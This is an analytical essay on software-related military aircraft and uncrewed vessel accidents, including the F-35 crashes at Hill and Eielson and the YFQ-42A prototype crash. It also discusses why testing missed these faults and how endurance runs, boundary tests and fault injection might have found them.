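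The wake disturbed the pressure at all the probes and ports at once. The software first excluded the left probe, which set off the warning. The right probe's readings then went outside the permitted limits several times over the three seconds. Each time, the software switched from its primary source of air data to a backup, then switched back when the right probe's readings were acceptable again.

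A sudden change of source could make the control surfaces jerk, because two sources rarely agree exactly. The designers therefore had the software add a smoothing correction, which the board calls a "sump" value, at each change. The correction faded over four seconds, and the designers assumed the software would change sources only once in that time. When it changed sources repeatedly, it added each new correction to what remained of the earlier ones.

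The board did not publish the size of the individual corrections, but a calculation with invented figures shows how quickly they could build up. Suppose that each change adds 10 degrees to the calculated angle of attack, and that this fades evenly to zero over four seconds. After a single change, the error starts at 10 degrees and soon disappears. If the software changes source every half second for three seconds, it makes seven changes. At the moment of the last one, the total is

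2.5 + 3.75 + 5 + 6.25 + 7.5 + 8.75 + 10 = 43.75 degrees.

The calculated angle of attack differed from the true one by more than 40 degrees, so the control law commanded movements for a flight condition the aircraft was not in.

The board did not explain why the errors built up as they did. One possible explanation is that the software switched to the backup when a probe's reading was extreme and switched back when the reading was normal. The first correction would then be much larger than the second, so the two would not cancel even though they were in opposite directions.

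The board found that the jet did not follow the pilot's commands. His commands always passed through the control law, which was now translating them into the wrong movements, so he lost control without any separate step to take it away from him.

### The simulator runs and the fleet's record

Investigators tried to reproduce the failure in the F-35 simulator at Hill. The simulator cannot generate wake turbulence, so they reproduced its effect on the air data. They excluded the left probe and intermittently excluded the right one as the simulated jet turned to land. Every attempt ended in a loss of control, with no apparent warning. When the pilot fought harder to keep control, the loss of control was more violent.

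The simulated jets crashed without the physical push of the wake, which is strong evidence that the push did not bring down the real jet. The runs are weaker evidence of the error's exact size, because the simulator is not an exact copy of the aircraft. The board does not give the number of attempts.

The F-35 fleet had flown more than 600,000 hours by then, and the board knew of no earlier case in which a wake had affected the air data system like this. Hardly any of those hours tested the combination that mattered, so the record offers limited reassurance. There may have been milder cases that nobody noticed. About 41 seconds before this jet entered the fatal wake, it flew through another patch of disturbed air that affected the same sensors for about two seconds. The pilot received no warning and the jet handled normally. Investigators found the earlier disturbance in the crash recorder,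 which nobody would have had much reason to search if the jet had landed uneventfully.

### The following distance

The only significant contributing factor the board found besides the air data errors was that the pilot had followed the jet ahead too closely. F-35s at Hill normally landed at least 3,000 feet apart, but the local rules required 9,000 feet in light winds, which let a wake linger near the runway. The pilot was about 3,600 feet behind.

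The supervisor in the control tower had declared the longer distance in effect. The fourth pilot in the formation collected the weather report for the others and passed on the wind, but did not mention the declaration. The board thought all four pilots should have known anyway, because the tower announced a 5-knot wind to the whole formation and the rules applied automatically at that speed.

The board also criticised the Air Force's general procedures for the F-35, which instructed pilots to increase their spacing when they expected wake turbulence but did not specify by how much. The equivalent guidance for the older F-16 required at least 6,000 feet of spacing and warned of moderate to severe turbulence at up to 7,000 feet.

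The spacing can reasonably be called a contributing factor, since the wake would probably have been weaker or gone at 9,000 feet. But the rule was meant to protect pilots from an unexpected roll close to the ground. No pilot could have known that it also happened to keep jets away from the trigger condition for a software fault. The second jet in the formation was also too close, 5,000 to 6,000 feet behind the first, and it landed without trouble.

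The Air Force considered a similar accident very unlikely, according to Defense News' *Software glitch during turbulence caused Air Force F-35 crash in Utah* (2023). Neither the article nor the board's report mentions a software fix, though the Air Force may have made one without announcing it. If so, it had hundreds of aircraft to update. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review of fiscal year 2025, counts 812 F-35s delivered to the American services.

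Changing the F-35's software has risks of its own. DOT&E reports that testers filed 17 deficiency reports against one new version, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing. The deficiencies were in combat functions, however, and DOT&E's review doesn't discuss the air data fault.

### Weight on wheels

The crash at Eielson began with a mechanical problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska*, the jet left its shelter at about 10:42 a.m. in a temperature of about −18 °C, then waited on the ground for 40 minutes while the crews of other jets dealt with minor faults. The hydraulic fluid in its landing gear was about 30 percent water, and the water froze.

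Each leg of the landing gear contains a strut, a shock absorber that shortens under the jet's weight and lengthens when the jet leaves the ground. The ice kept the nose strut from lengthening fully after take-off. The nose gear could not retract properly, and when the pilot lowered it, the wheel pointed about 17 degrees to the left.

The state of the struts also affected the software. The War Zone's *Dramatic F-35 Crash At Alaskan Air Base Caused By Iced-Up Landing Gear* (2025) quotes the board's description of three control laws, one for ordinary flight, one for take-off and landing, and one for a jet on the ground. A jet on the ground needs its own control law because its wheels stop it from rolling and pitching freely. If the software kept correcting for the missing response, it would push the control surfaces further and further.

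The software reads five "weight-on-wheels" sensors, two on each main leg and one on the nose leg, which detect whether the struts have lengthened. If at least three indicate that the jet's weight is on its wheels, the software applies the ground control law. The designers intended the system to keep working even when several sensors failed. But if a main strut sticks before it reaches a set length, its sensors will indicate weight on the wheels even in flight. The board warned that a pilot flying under the ground control law should expect to lose control.

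### The call and the two touch-and-go landings

The pilot had 555 hours in the F-35 and nearly 1,700 in the A-10 attack aircraft. After the usual checklists failed to straighten the wheel, the supervisor in the control tower arranged a conference call with Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. The five engineers on the call were a senior software engineer, a flight safety engineer and three landing gear specialists, according to Lendon in *F-35 pilot held 50-minute airborne conference call with engineers*. The jet circled for about 50 minutes while they worked out a plan.

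The crooked wheel made it unsafe to stop the jet with the runway's arresting cable, and an ordinary landing might have tipped the jet over or sent it off the side of the runway. The group therefore advised a touch-and-go, in which the aircraft lands and takes off again without stopping. They hoped that contact with the runway would straighten the wheel.

The pilot tried this at 12:18 p.m., but the wheel stayed crooked. The group then suggested a second attempt at a higher speed, which he made at 12:48.

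Each landing compressed the main struts, and ice then kept one from fully extending again: the right strut after the first touch-and-go and the left after the second. If both right-leg sensors then indicated that the jet was on the ground, the software needed only one more for a majority. The magazine reports that the nose strut was also stuck by then. But the jet flew normally for another half hour, so presumably the nose sensor was still indicating flight or the software had excluded it as faulty.

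When the left strut stuck, all the sensors that the software treated as valid indicated that the jet was on the ground. The software switched to the ground control law while the jet was flying at more than 250 miles an hour. The jet began to oscillate and stopped responding to the pilot's inputs, and he ejected 372 feet above the runway. The jet then climbed to more than 2,600 feet, stalled, and fell almost vertically onto the airfield.

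As with the Osprey's reset button, the remedy for a mechanical failure at Eielson did more harm than the failure itself, although the Eielson remedy was improvised. Attempts to straighten a crooked nose wheel, which had made landing risky, left the aircraft impossible to fly.

### The earlier warning and the second jet

In April 2024, nine months before the 2025 crash, Lockheed Martin warned in a maintenance newsletter that the main gear's weight-on-wheels switches had a history of failing from internal damage. The switches failed more often in extreme cold, when crews prepared a jet in a heated hangar and it took off after 20 to 40 minutes outside. The company also warned that ignoring the resulting fault codes could make the jet handle erratically and become difficult to control.

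The board thought that people on the call could have consulted this newsletter, because they had fault codes from the jet. It concluded that if they had done so, they would probably have advised a normal landing to a full stop or a planned ejection instead of a second touch-and-go. It listed decisions by the crew and the call participants among the factors that contributed substantially to the crash.

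This criticism seems fair, although the warning did not quite match the emergency. The newsletter described broken switches, while the switches at Eielson were probably working and correctly registered that the struts had not lengthened. But the consequence was the same, and the time in the cold was close. The engineers worked for the company that had published the newsletter, so evidently not everyone who might need the warning knew about it. A maintenance newsletter is also a poor place for a warning about losing control in flight.

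On 6 February, nine days after the crash, watery fluid also froze in the landing gear of another F-35 at Eielson. This jet had spent less time outside and the weather was warmer. Its nose wheel also pointed to the left, but the pilot didn't notice and landed normally.

Investigators took the second jet's landing as evidence that the first pilot could have landed safely without trying either touch-and-go. One landing is limited evidence, especially since ice may have affected the second jet's struts less. It also happened too late to help the people on the call, who had to choose between a landing nobody had tried with this damage and a manoeuvre that looked fairly harmless.

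### Whether these were software faults

The board investigating the Hill crash found that the flight control system, the air data sensors and the sensors' built-in software all operated as designed. But it listed the automated system among the contributing factors, because the air data application gave the flight controls faulty information after adding the smoothing corrections together. Air & Space Forces Magazine and Defense News were less guarded, and both attributed the crash to a "glitch".

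These findings are compatible if the design was wrong. The designers allowed for one change of source every four seconds, and the software could not safely handle more. If the designers specified that the corrections should add up, the fault was in the specification. If they wanted each new correction to replace the last and the programmers overlooked this, the fault was in the code, although that would fit less well with the finding that everything worked as designed.

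The fault was in the software. Nothing on the jet was broken, and it had briefly flown through rough air of a kind that F-35 pilots meet regularly. The software had already excluded the readings it classified as unreliable, so the excessive error came from its own corrections.

The Eielson crash is a harder case. The 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash* reports the board's conclusion that water in the hydraulic fluid caused the accident. The board also found serious lapses in how the squadron handled the fluid. The squadron was short of staff, had no dedicated hazardous materials manager, left its barrels unlocked, and kept patchy records of which equipment had serviced which aircraft. The software applied its rule correctly to the readings it received, and those readings would have been right if the fluid had been clean.

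There is a good argument for not classing these crashes as software accidents. No program can handle every possible combination of broken parts. If every mechanical failure that the software mishandles counts as a specification fault, almost every mechanical accident in a computerised aircraft becomes a software accident, and the term stops being useful.

But this combination was foreseeable. Lockheed Martin knew that the switches were unreliable in the cold and that false indications could make the jet hard to control, and the Air Force based F-35s in Alaska, where such cold is normal. Avižienis and colleagues judge a system by its purpose. By that standard, a system for choosing between air and ground control laws has failed if it chooses the ground laws when the jet is several hundred feet in the air.

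Eielson therefore seems to be a case in which contaminated fluid exposed a weakness in the specification. Clean fluid, the remedy that follows from the board's finding, would have prevented this crash. A better rule for deciding whether the jet was on the ground might also have prevented it, and would protect against false readings with other causes, such as the damaged switches described in the newsletter.

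### Why agreement among the sensors gave no protection

Designers use several sensors so that the software can outvote a faulty one. Suppose that each of five sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely indicating "on the ground" during a flight, and that they fail independently. The chance that at least three do so is about

10 × 0.001³ = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million, because there are ten ways to choose three sensors from five.

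That figure does not apply to the F-35, because its five sensors measure the positions of only three struts. Each main leg has two sensors, so one stuck strut can make both give false readings, and any two stuck struts can produce a false majority. Even the struts do not fail independently if mechanics fill them with fluid from the same contaminated barrel. The table gives each event the same invented probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight to show how much the result depends on which parts fail together.

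| What goes wrong independently | What a false majority requires | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Individual sensors | At least three of five sensors fail | About 1 in 100 million |
| Individual struts | At least two of three struts stick | About 1 in 330,000 |
| The fluid supply | One bad batch freezes all the struts | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding more sensors to the same struts would improve the first figure and leave the other two almost unchanged. It could also lead analysts to overestimate the system's safety if they assumed that each sensor failed independently.

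Voting among sensors can also hide an error they all share. When one sensor disagrees with the others, the software can exclude it and warn the pilot. At Eielson, the sensors treated as valid came to agree, so comparing them could not reveal that they were all wrong. Agreement is good evidence only when no single cause is likely to make all the sensors wrong.

At Hill, the software detected a problem with its probes. The aircraft had probes on opposite sides as a precaution against damage to one of them, but the wake reached both. The software then repeatedly excluded the right-hand probe and brought it back, which created a new error that was worse than a brief disturbance. Better detection would not have been enough, because the software also needed a safe way to keep flying after it rejected bad readings. For example, the designers could have limited the total correction or made the software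 stay with its backup source for a few seconds before returning to the probe.

As the board describes the rule, the weight-on-wheels sensors alone could put the Eielson jet into its ground control law. The jet needed a measurement that ice in the struts could not affect, such as its height above the runway, which would have contradicted the sensors. Airspeed alone would have been less useful, because a jet also moves fast on the ground during take-off and just after landing.

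An extra check could also fail, and might keep a jet in its in-flight control law after it had landed. The Airbus accident at Warsaw shows the danger of that error, because the aircraft's braking program did not recognise the landing quickly enough. To make the F-35 safe, designers therefore have to consider both how much evidence the software needs before it applies its ground control law and what happens if that evidence is missing when the jet is on the runway.

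## The crash of an uncrewed combat aircraft prototype, 2026

On 6 April 2026, an uncrewed jet called the YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a private airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the jet but injured nobody. General Atomics, which built the jet for the US Air Force and owns the airport, later said that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The Air Force took part in the review behind the manufacturer's account but does not appear to have published its own report, so there is much less evidence than for the F-35 crashes.

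### The aircraft and its software

The YFQ-42A is a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a semi-autonomous jet that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters under their pilots' direction. Aerospace Testing International reports that it has a single engine and that General Atomics derived it from the XQ-67A, an earlier uncrewed aircraft. It first flew in August 2025, and the company had built several by the time of the crash.

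Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes two layers of software. The mission autonomy software, or "AI pilot", which Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were developing, turns a person's general directions into specific manoeuvres. The flight autonomy software, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. General Atomics attributed the crash to the autopilot, so the accident is not evidence that an AI pilot made a bad decision. If the company is right, the crash has more in common with the F-35 crash at Hill, where the flight control software worked from wrong numbers.

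The Air Force also does not plan to use the jet as an autonomous weapon. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that the service says a human operator will always decide whether to release a weapon.

### What General Atomics disclosed

General Atomics announced the crash the same day. Its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) gave the time as about 1 p.m. and said the company had paused test flights while it investigated. Flights resumed on 20 May, just over six weeks later, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026).

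General Atomics blamed the crash on "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), published the next day. By then it had changed the software, and unnamed "technical authorities" had approved the changes after what the company called a stringent evaluation.

Ryan's paraphrase of the cause in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, a calculation issue "involving" the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, is ambiguous. The autopilot may have calculated those two values wrongly, or it may have had the right values and calculated the wrong control movements for them. On either reading, the autopilot's commands did not suit the aircraft.

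David Alexander, the president of the General Atomics division that built the jet, told Aviation Week that the fault came from a new, high-performance autopilot that the company had developed for this prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026). General Atomics says that its Predator family of drones has flown more than 9 million hours, but that record is little evidence about a new autopilot. Reusing an old one would not have been clearly safer, as the loss of the Ariane 5 showed.

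### Why weight and balance matter at take-off

General Atomics did not explain in its statements how the miscalculation brought the jet down, but the general aerodynamics are well understood. An aircraft cannot be weighed in flight, so its software typically adds up the known weights of the airframe, the fuel and anything else aboard, then calculates the aircraft's center of gravity.

Weight determines how fast the jet must go to leave the ground. At a given angle of attack, lift grows with the square of airspeed, so the speed required is proportional to the square root of the weight:

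v ∝ √W.

If a jet is 20 percent heavier than the weight its autopilot uses, it needs to fly at √1.2 times the calculated speed, or nearly 10 percent faster. At the calculated speed, its wings produce only 83 percent of the lift it needs. The autopilot can make up the difference by raising the nose further, but this adds drag and brings the wings closer to a stall.

The centre of gravity affects how strongly the jet responds to its controls. When an aircraft's nose rises, the wings and tail produce extra lift, which acts at the neutral point. On a stable aircraft, this point is a little behind the centre of gravity, so the extra lift pushes the nose back down. The larger the gap between the two points, the more the aircraft resists a change in its angle of attack, and the further its control surfaces must move to produce one.

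An example with invented figures shows how sensitive this is. Suppose that an empty jet has a mass of 3,000 kilograms, centred 5.0 metres behind its nose, and carries 1,000 kilograms of fuel, centred 5.4 metres behind its nose. The centre of gravity is the average of the two positions, weighted by mass:

(3,000 × 5.0 + 1,000 × 5.4) ÷ 4,000 = 5.1 metres.

If the neutral point is at 5.2 metres, the gap is 10 centimetres. If the program wrongly places the fuel at 5.0 metres, an error of 40 centimetres, it calculates a centre of gravity of 5.0 metres and a gap of 20 centimetres. It then moves the control surfaces twice as far as it should. A command meant to raise the angle of attack by 4 degrees would raise it by about 8 if nothing corrected it.

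If the true centre of gravity is behind the neutral point, the extra lift pushes the nose up instead of down. Some fighters are designed to fly this way, but they can do so only because their software corrects them continuously. An autopilot that had calculated that the aircraft was stable might not correct it quickly or strongly enough.

Real autopilots also measure how the aircraft responds and adjust their commands, so they can usually tolerate modest errors. They have the least opportunity to do this at take-off, because the jet is slow, so its control surfaces produce little force, and it has very little height in which to recover. It is also usually carrying the most fuel then, so a mistake about the fuel would have its largest effect.

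### What remains unknown

The company has not disclosed the size or direction of the error, or whether it came from the code, the specification, or a wrong figure entered into the program, such as the amount of fuel. A software change does not rule out a wrong entry, because engineers might respond to one by making the program check its inputs.

The trigger condition is also unknown. YFQ-42As had been flying for almost eight months. If they had used this autopilot throughout, something about the April flight must have been different, perhaps an unfamiliar load or a recent software change. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversaw the programme for the Air Force, told reporters that "we pushed the envelope", which in flight testing normally means going beyond conditions already tried. People also use the phrase loosely, so this is only weak evidence that the flight did so.

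General Atomics had a commercial interest in the explanation because the Air Force was about to decide which CCAs to put into production, and a software error the company had already corrected would worry a buyer less than a weakness in the airframe. But the Air Force took part in the review and was the likely buyer, so it had good reason to reject a false account. Helfrich's statement did not mention the autopilot, but he endorsed the return to flight. The general explanation is therefore probably right, though nobody outside the review can check it.

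### A failure in testing

The jet had nobody aboard, and General Atomics was flying it from its own airport in the desert, where a crash was unlikely to hit anyone. By contrast, the Osprey's four Marines had no means of escape, and both F-35 pilots had to eject close to the ground. C. Mark Brinkley, a company spokesman, told Aerospace Testing International that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended", which is fair as far as people's safety is concerned.

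The aircraft was also relatively cheap. Báo Mới's *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, puts the Air Force's earlier target price at $20 million per CCA in mass production. A prototype may well cost more, but each of the lost F-35s was worth more than eight times that target.

No pilot was aboard to feel that the jet was responding oddly, and the company has not said whether anyone on the ground noticed or tried to intervene. A pilot might not have saved the jet, as the crash at Hill showed. Pilots were more useful in the F-22s, where they had hours to follow their tankers home.

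The strongest point in the programme's favour is that the fault appeared during testing. The Patriot, the F-22 and the F-35 were already in service when their faults caused failures, and Marines were already flying the Osprey. Helfrich told Defense One that the response to the crash supported the Air Force's decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. He is right that it is much better to discover a fault in a test flight than in a war, but discovering this one meant losing the aircraft, and neither the company nor the Air Force has disclosed which simulations or ground tests preceded the flight.

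The Air Force had a second type of CCA, Anduril's YFQ-44A. Airmen flew several sorties with it in the week that General Atomics paused its flights. Helfrich credited this "multi-vendor approach" with keeping the programme moving. As with the military GPS receivers, buying from more than one manufacturer meant that a fault in one design did not stop everything.

### The production schedule

The test programme is more reassuring if more testing comes before large numbers of aircraft enter service. In May, officials expected to make the production decision by the end of September. But D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, reported awards to both General Atomics and Anduril on 17 June, ten weeks after the crash and four weeks after the YFQ-42A resumed flying.

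Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors, reports that the contracts cover the first 150 aircraft. Alexander said in June that manufacturing was "already well underway". In September the Air Force named the General Atomics jet Vengeance, and Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a target of at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032. Báo Mới also reports this target and says Meink thought the Air Force might exceed it.

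Signing a production contract soon after a crash is not necessarily reckless, because the first production aircraft take time to build, test flights can continue in the meantime, and engineers can change software more easily than a wing. The YFQ-42A was still reaching new stages of testing late in the year. On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the jet had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target. Firing or dropping a weapon changes an aircraft's weight and often its balance, so such tests exercise the kind of calculations that General Atomics blamed for the crash.

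But the schedule weakens Helfrich's argument about where the Air Force is taking its risks. If production aircraft arrive before testers have tried the unusual loads and conditions, some of the risk moves from testing to operations, and any fault left in the autopilot will be in every aircraft. The Air Force also had yet to choose a supplier for the mission autonomy software. At an event on 28 September, more than three months after the production contracts, Helfrich said it was "getting close" to a choice, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* (2026). Testers will still have to try the chosen software with each aircraft's autopilot.

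### The Navy's uncrewed boats, 2025

The US Navy had two accidents while testing uncrewed boats off California in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy command said the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent it.

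Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length, attributes the incident to human error. By her account, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled a safety lock, and the boat switched into its autonomous mode. In that mode it had to stay 80 metres from every other object, which it presumably could not do while tied to a towboat. The software may therefore have followed its rules in a situation its designers had meant the lock to prevent. Letting one mistaken message disable the lock was still poor design, and the Navy's programme later added a physical button to block such commands.

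In July, one boat stalled during a test, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos that show the collision but not its cause. One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. No public account explains why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one. The software problem may have stopped the first boat, but a sensor fault or an operator's mistake could also have contributed to the collision.

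## Why testing missed these faults and what might have found them

Testers could have reproduced nearly all of these failures cheaply if they had thought of the right test. The answers in the fourth column of the table are judgements, not official findings. The F-22 row gives the most likely trigger because the Air Force never confirmed one.

| Case | Trigger condition | Operating assumption that failed | Would a cheap test have reproduced it? | Time from first sign to repair |
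|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | About 20 hours of running without a restart | A battery runs for only a few hours at a time | Yes, a run of one day | 5 days to write the correction, 15 to get it to Dhahran |
| Osprey, 2000 | A burst in one stretch of hydraulic line, then a press of the reset button | A reset is harmless after a hydraulic failure | Yes, on a rig with the line disabled | The crash was the first sign; repair date unpublished |
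| F-22, 2007 | Crossing the 180° meridian | Longitude changes smoothly | Yes, a simulated crossing with the real navigation unit | About 2 days |
| GPS receivers, 2010 | The first broadcast of a new message | Every receiver can check the new message | Yes, with one receiver of each model | 2 weeks to start a temporary fix; permanent fix still going out after nearly 5 months |
| F-35 at Hill, 2022 | Several changes of air data source within four seconds | The source changes only once in four seconds | Yes, in an existing simulator | No published repair |
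| F-35 at Eielson, 2025 | Ice stops the landing gear struts from extending in flight | Most of the sensors will not be wrong together | Probably, by feeding false readings to a simulator | A warning nine months before the crash; no published software repair |
| YFQ-42A, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 6 weeks |

These tests look easy partly because we now know the triggers. Engineers who know that a Patriot battery loses its targets after running for 20 hours can quickly design a test for it. Before the fault was known, they would have had to choose that test from thousands of others that seemed at least as useful. But some of the triggers were quite ordinary, such as a pilot following the emergency manual or a fighter crossing the date line on its way from Hawaii to Japan.

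Some tests came close to finding these faults but used a substitute for the part that later failed. Boeing had checked the Osprey's failure cases by analysis instead of on its rig. The Air Force had tested its new GPS software with receivers other than the ones that failed. If the unverified memo about the F-22s is right, most of the laboratory flights across the date line used simulated navigation readings.

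In *Mission-Critical Systems* (1992), GAO reviewed its earlier findings on 15 military systems and listed eight for inadequate testing methods. The Patriot was one of them, because the Army had not tested it for long running times. The Navy planned to test part of a patrol aircraft's computer system with a model that did not accurately represent it. The contractor for the C-17 transport aircraft dropped some whole-system tests to meet the first-flight date. GAO chose these systems from its own case studies, so eight in 15 is not a reliable estimate of how common the problem was.

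### Two kinds of rarity

The Patriot's clock error was harmless for the first few hours a battery ran, but was certain to defeat tracking after about 20. If testers had run a battery 1,000 times for 8 hours each, restarting it every time, they would have spent about 11 months on the tests, and a Scud would never have left the range gate. A single 24-hour run would have revealed the fault. The F-22 and GPS faults also lay beyond a boundary that ordinary use had not yet crossed, so more hours of the same testing would not have revealed any of the three.

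The Osprey crash required a chance combination of events. More hours of testing make such a combination more likely to occur, but the number of hours needed can be very large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shared hydraulic line burst once every 50,000 flight hours, and that the crew had time to press the reset button in half of those cases. The combination would then occur once every 100,000 hours, and the chance of it occurring during the Osprey's 3,883 hours of test flying would have been less than 4 percent.

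The wake at Hill was also a chance trigger, because F-35s often flew through wakes without harm. The Eielson accident combined a predictable condition, the extreme cold that arrives there every winter, with a chance one, water in the hydraulic fluid.

### What failure-free hours can prove

For chance triggers, statisticians can calculate how much a clean record proves. Let λ be the true failure rate per hour. If failures occur at random, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

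λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n per hour. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures in that time would be less than 5 percent.

The F-35 fleet had flown about 600,000 hours before the Hill crash with no known failure of that kind. The upper bound on the failure rate was therefore 3 ÷ 600,000, or 5 failures per million hours. This means the record could not rule out a fault that would destroy one aircraft a year in a fleet that flies 200,000 hours a year.

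The crash does not make the estimate much more precise, because one failure in 600,000 hours is roughly consistent with any rate from less than one crash a century to nearly two a year.

The Panel to Review the V-22 Program compared the reliability requirements for different aircraft's flight control systems. The last two columns below apply the 3/n rule to those requirements.

| Aircraft | Catastrophic failures allowed | Failure-free hours needed | Time for a fleet flying 200,000 hours a year |
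|---|---|---|---|
| F-18 fighter | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1.5 years |
| Military helicopters | 1 in 400,000 hours | 1.2 million | 6 years |
| Osprey and C-17 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 150 years |
| Boeing 777 airliner | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 15,000 years |

Even if the Osprey's test flights had been free of flight control failures, they could have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,300 hours. The requirement was more than 7,000 times stricter.

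In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing could not practically establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion 10-hour missions. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also examined statistical models that extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers remove faults, and found that these models also required impractical amounts of testing.

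In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini approached the question differently in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They concluded that if a program has run for t hours without failing, somebody with no other information should give it about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. They thought that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar products, could support only modest claims beyond what testing had shown.

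Testing can still demonstrate a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, though an aircraft may have to enter service before its fleet can accumulate enough hours. But all these calculations assume that test hours resemble hours of use, and the F-22s' earlier flying did not resemble a crossing of the date line.

### Endurance runs and boundary tests

An endurance run operates a system for at least as long as its users might. The Army could have left a Patriot computer running for a day and then given it simulated Scuds to track. It had a place to do this at least after the war, when GAO auditors intercepted simulated Scuds at a Patriot software test facility in Huntsville during their review. The testers would have needed to check the tracking as well as the computer, because the computer at Dhahran was still running normally when the missile arrived.

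None of the other known faults depended on running time, so endurance runs would not have found them. The runs also take as long as the period they cover. A counter that stores milliseconds in 32 bits overflows after 2^32 milliseconds, or 49.7 days, and few test programmes can spare a system for that long.

Testers can often avoid the wait by starting the clock near its limit. If they had set the Patriot's counter to 3.6 million ticks, they would have seen the 100-hour error in the first minute. This shortcut misses faults that build up as a program does its work, such as memory it never releases.

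Setting the clock forward is a boundary test, like flying a simulated F-22 across the date line. Boundary tests are probably the cheapest remedy. Testers can list each counter's limits and the dates and longitudes at which the rules change, then try values on both sides. They can also list the types of message a receiver must handle and try each one. These tests would have caught the Patriot and F-22 faults, and the GPS fault too if the testers had obtained the right receivers.

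The boundaries are hard to find. At Hill, the critical limit was the four seconds that a smoothing correction took to fade. No pilot or outside tester would have had reason to consider that figure, but the designers had chosen it and could have tried two changes of source within that time.

Testers also have to go beyond the limits set for users. An earlier Osprey crash shows why, although its cause was aerodynamic. According to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, the flight manual warned pilots not to descend faster than 800 feet per minute at less than 40 knots. Test pilots tried ten combinations of low speed and descent rate, with no descent faster than 1,700 feet per minute. The Naval Air Systems Command then ended the tests because operational testers accepted the limit. In April 2000, an Osprey descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute in Arizona lost lift on one side, rolled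 over and crashed, killing 19 Marines. Test pilots later tried faster descents and entered the dangerous condition seven times.

### Fault injection

Instead of waiting for a chance combination, testers can use fault injection to create one deliberately, by disabling a part or feeding in false readings. If a hydraulic line bursts once in 50,000 hours, testers can disconnect it on a rig and see the effects in one test. Fault injection could have revealed both the Osprey fault and the one at Hill, where investigators crashed the simulated jet on every attempt.

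Testing is difficult mainly because failures can combine in so many ways. A system with 500 parts that can fail has 500 possible single failures, 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million sets of three. Nobody can test all of them with a pilot and real hydraulics.

But testers do not need to treat every combination as equally likely. An Osprey crew facing a hydraulic failure would follow the procedure for it, so testing each failure with its own procedure would take hundreds of tests rather than millions. If engineers listed only the failures that could share a single cause, such as water in the hydraulic fluid or a night at −30 °C, their list would be much shorter than the 124,750 possible pairs and would probably include the two stuck struts at Eielson.

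Fault injection is harder when a fault depends on timing. A tester who switched off a probe and left it off would not have found the fault at Hill, because the errors accumulated only when the readings repeatedly went bad and recovered. Fault injection also requires equipment that can reproduce the failure, which for the Osprey meant a rig that could include a pilot.

### Data recorders and regression tests

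Recorders can reveal a fault before it does harm, but only if it has already been active. Israeli recorders exposed the Patriot's drift two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. If the Air Force had routinely searched its F-35 recordings for disturbances like the milder one that preceded the Hill crash, it might have found similar episodes on flights that ended safely.

Such searches take analysts' time, and somebody has to act on the results. The Patriot Project Office had the Israeli data but missed what it implied about a battery that ran all day. The recorders may also carry a risk, as American commanders feared in 1991. Recorders would have given no warning of the F-22 or GPS faults, because the first sign of each was a complete failure.

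Regression testing repeats earlier tests after a software change. Engineers can automate many of these tests, but the collection grows with each version and someone has to maintain it. The F-35's recent deficiency reports suggest that faults are missed when there are too few regression tests.

GAO found the same weakness decades earlier in the combat system for the Navy's Seawolf submarine. The Navy had not ensured that retesting was thorough enough to show whether changes to a large software component had harmed other parts of it. The Navy also treated an upgrade to a submarine-hunting helicopter's computers as a minor modification and did not ensure that it met the requirements for operational testing. GAO thought the upgraded system differed significantly from the approved one.

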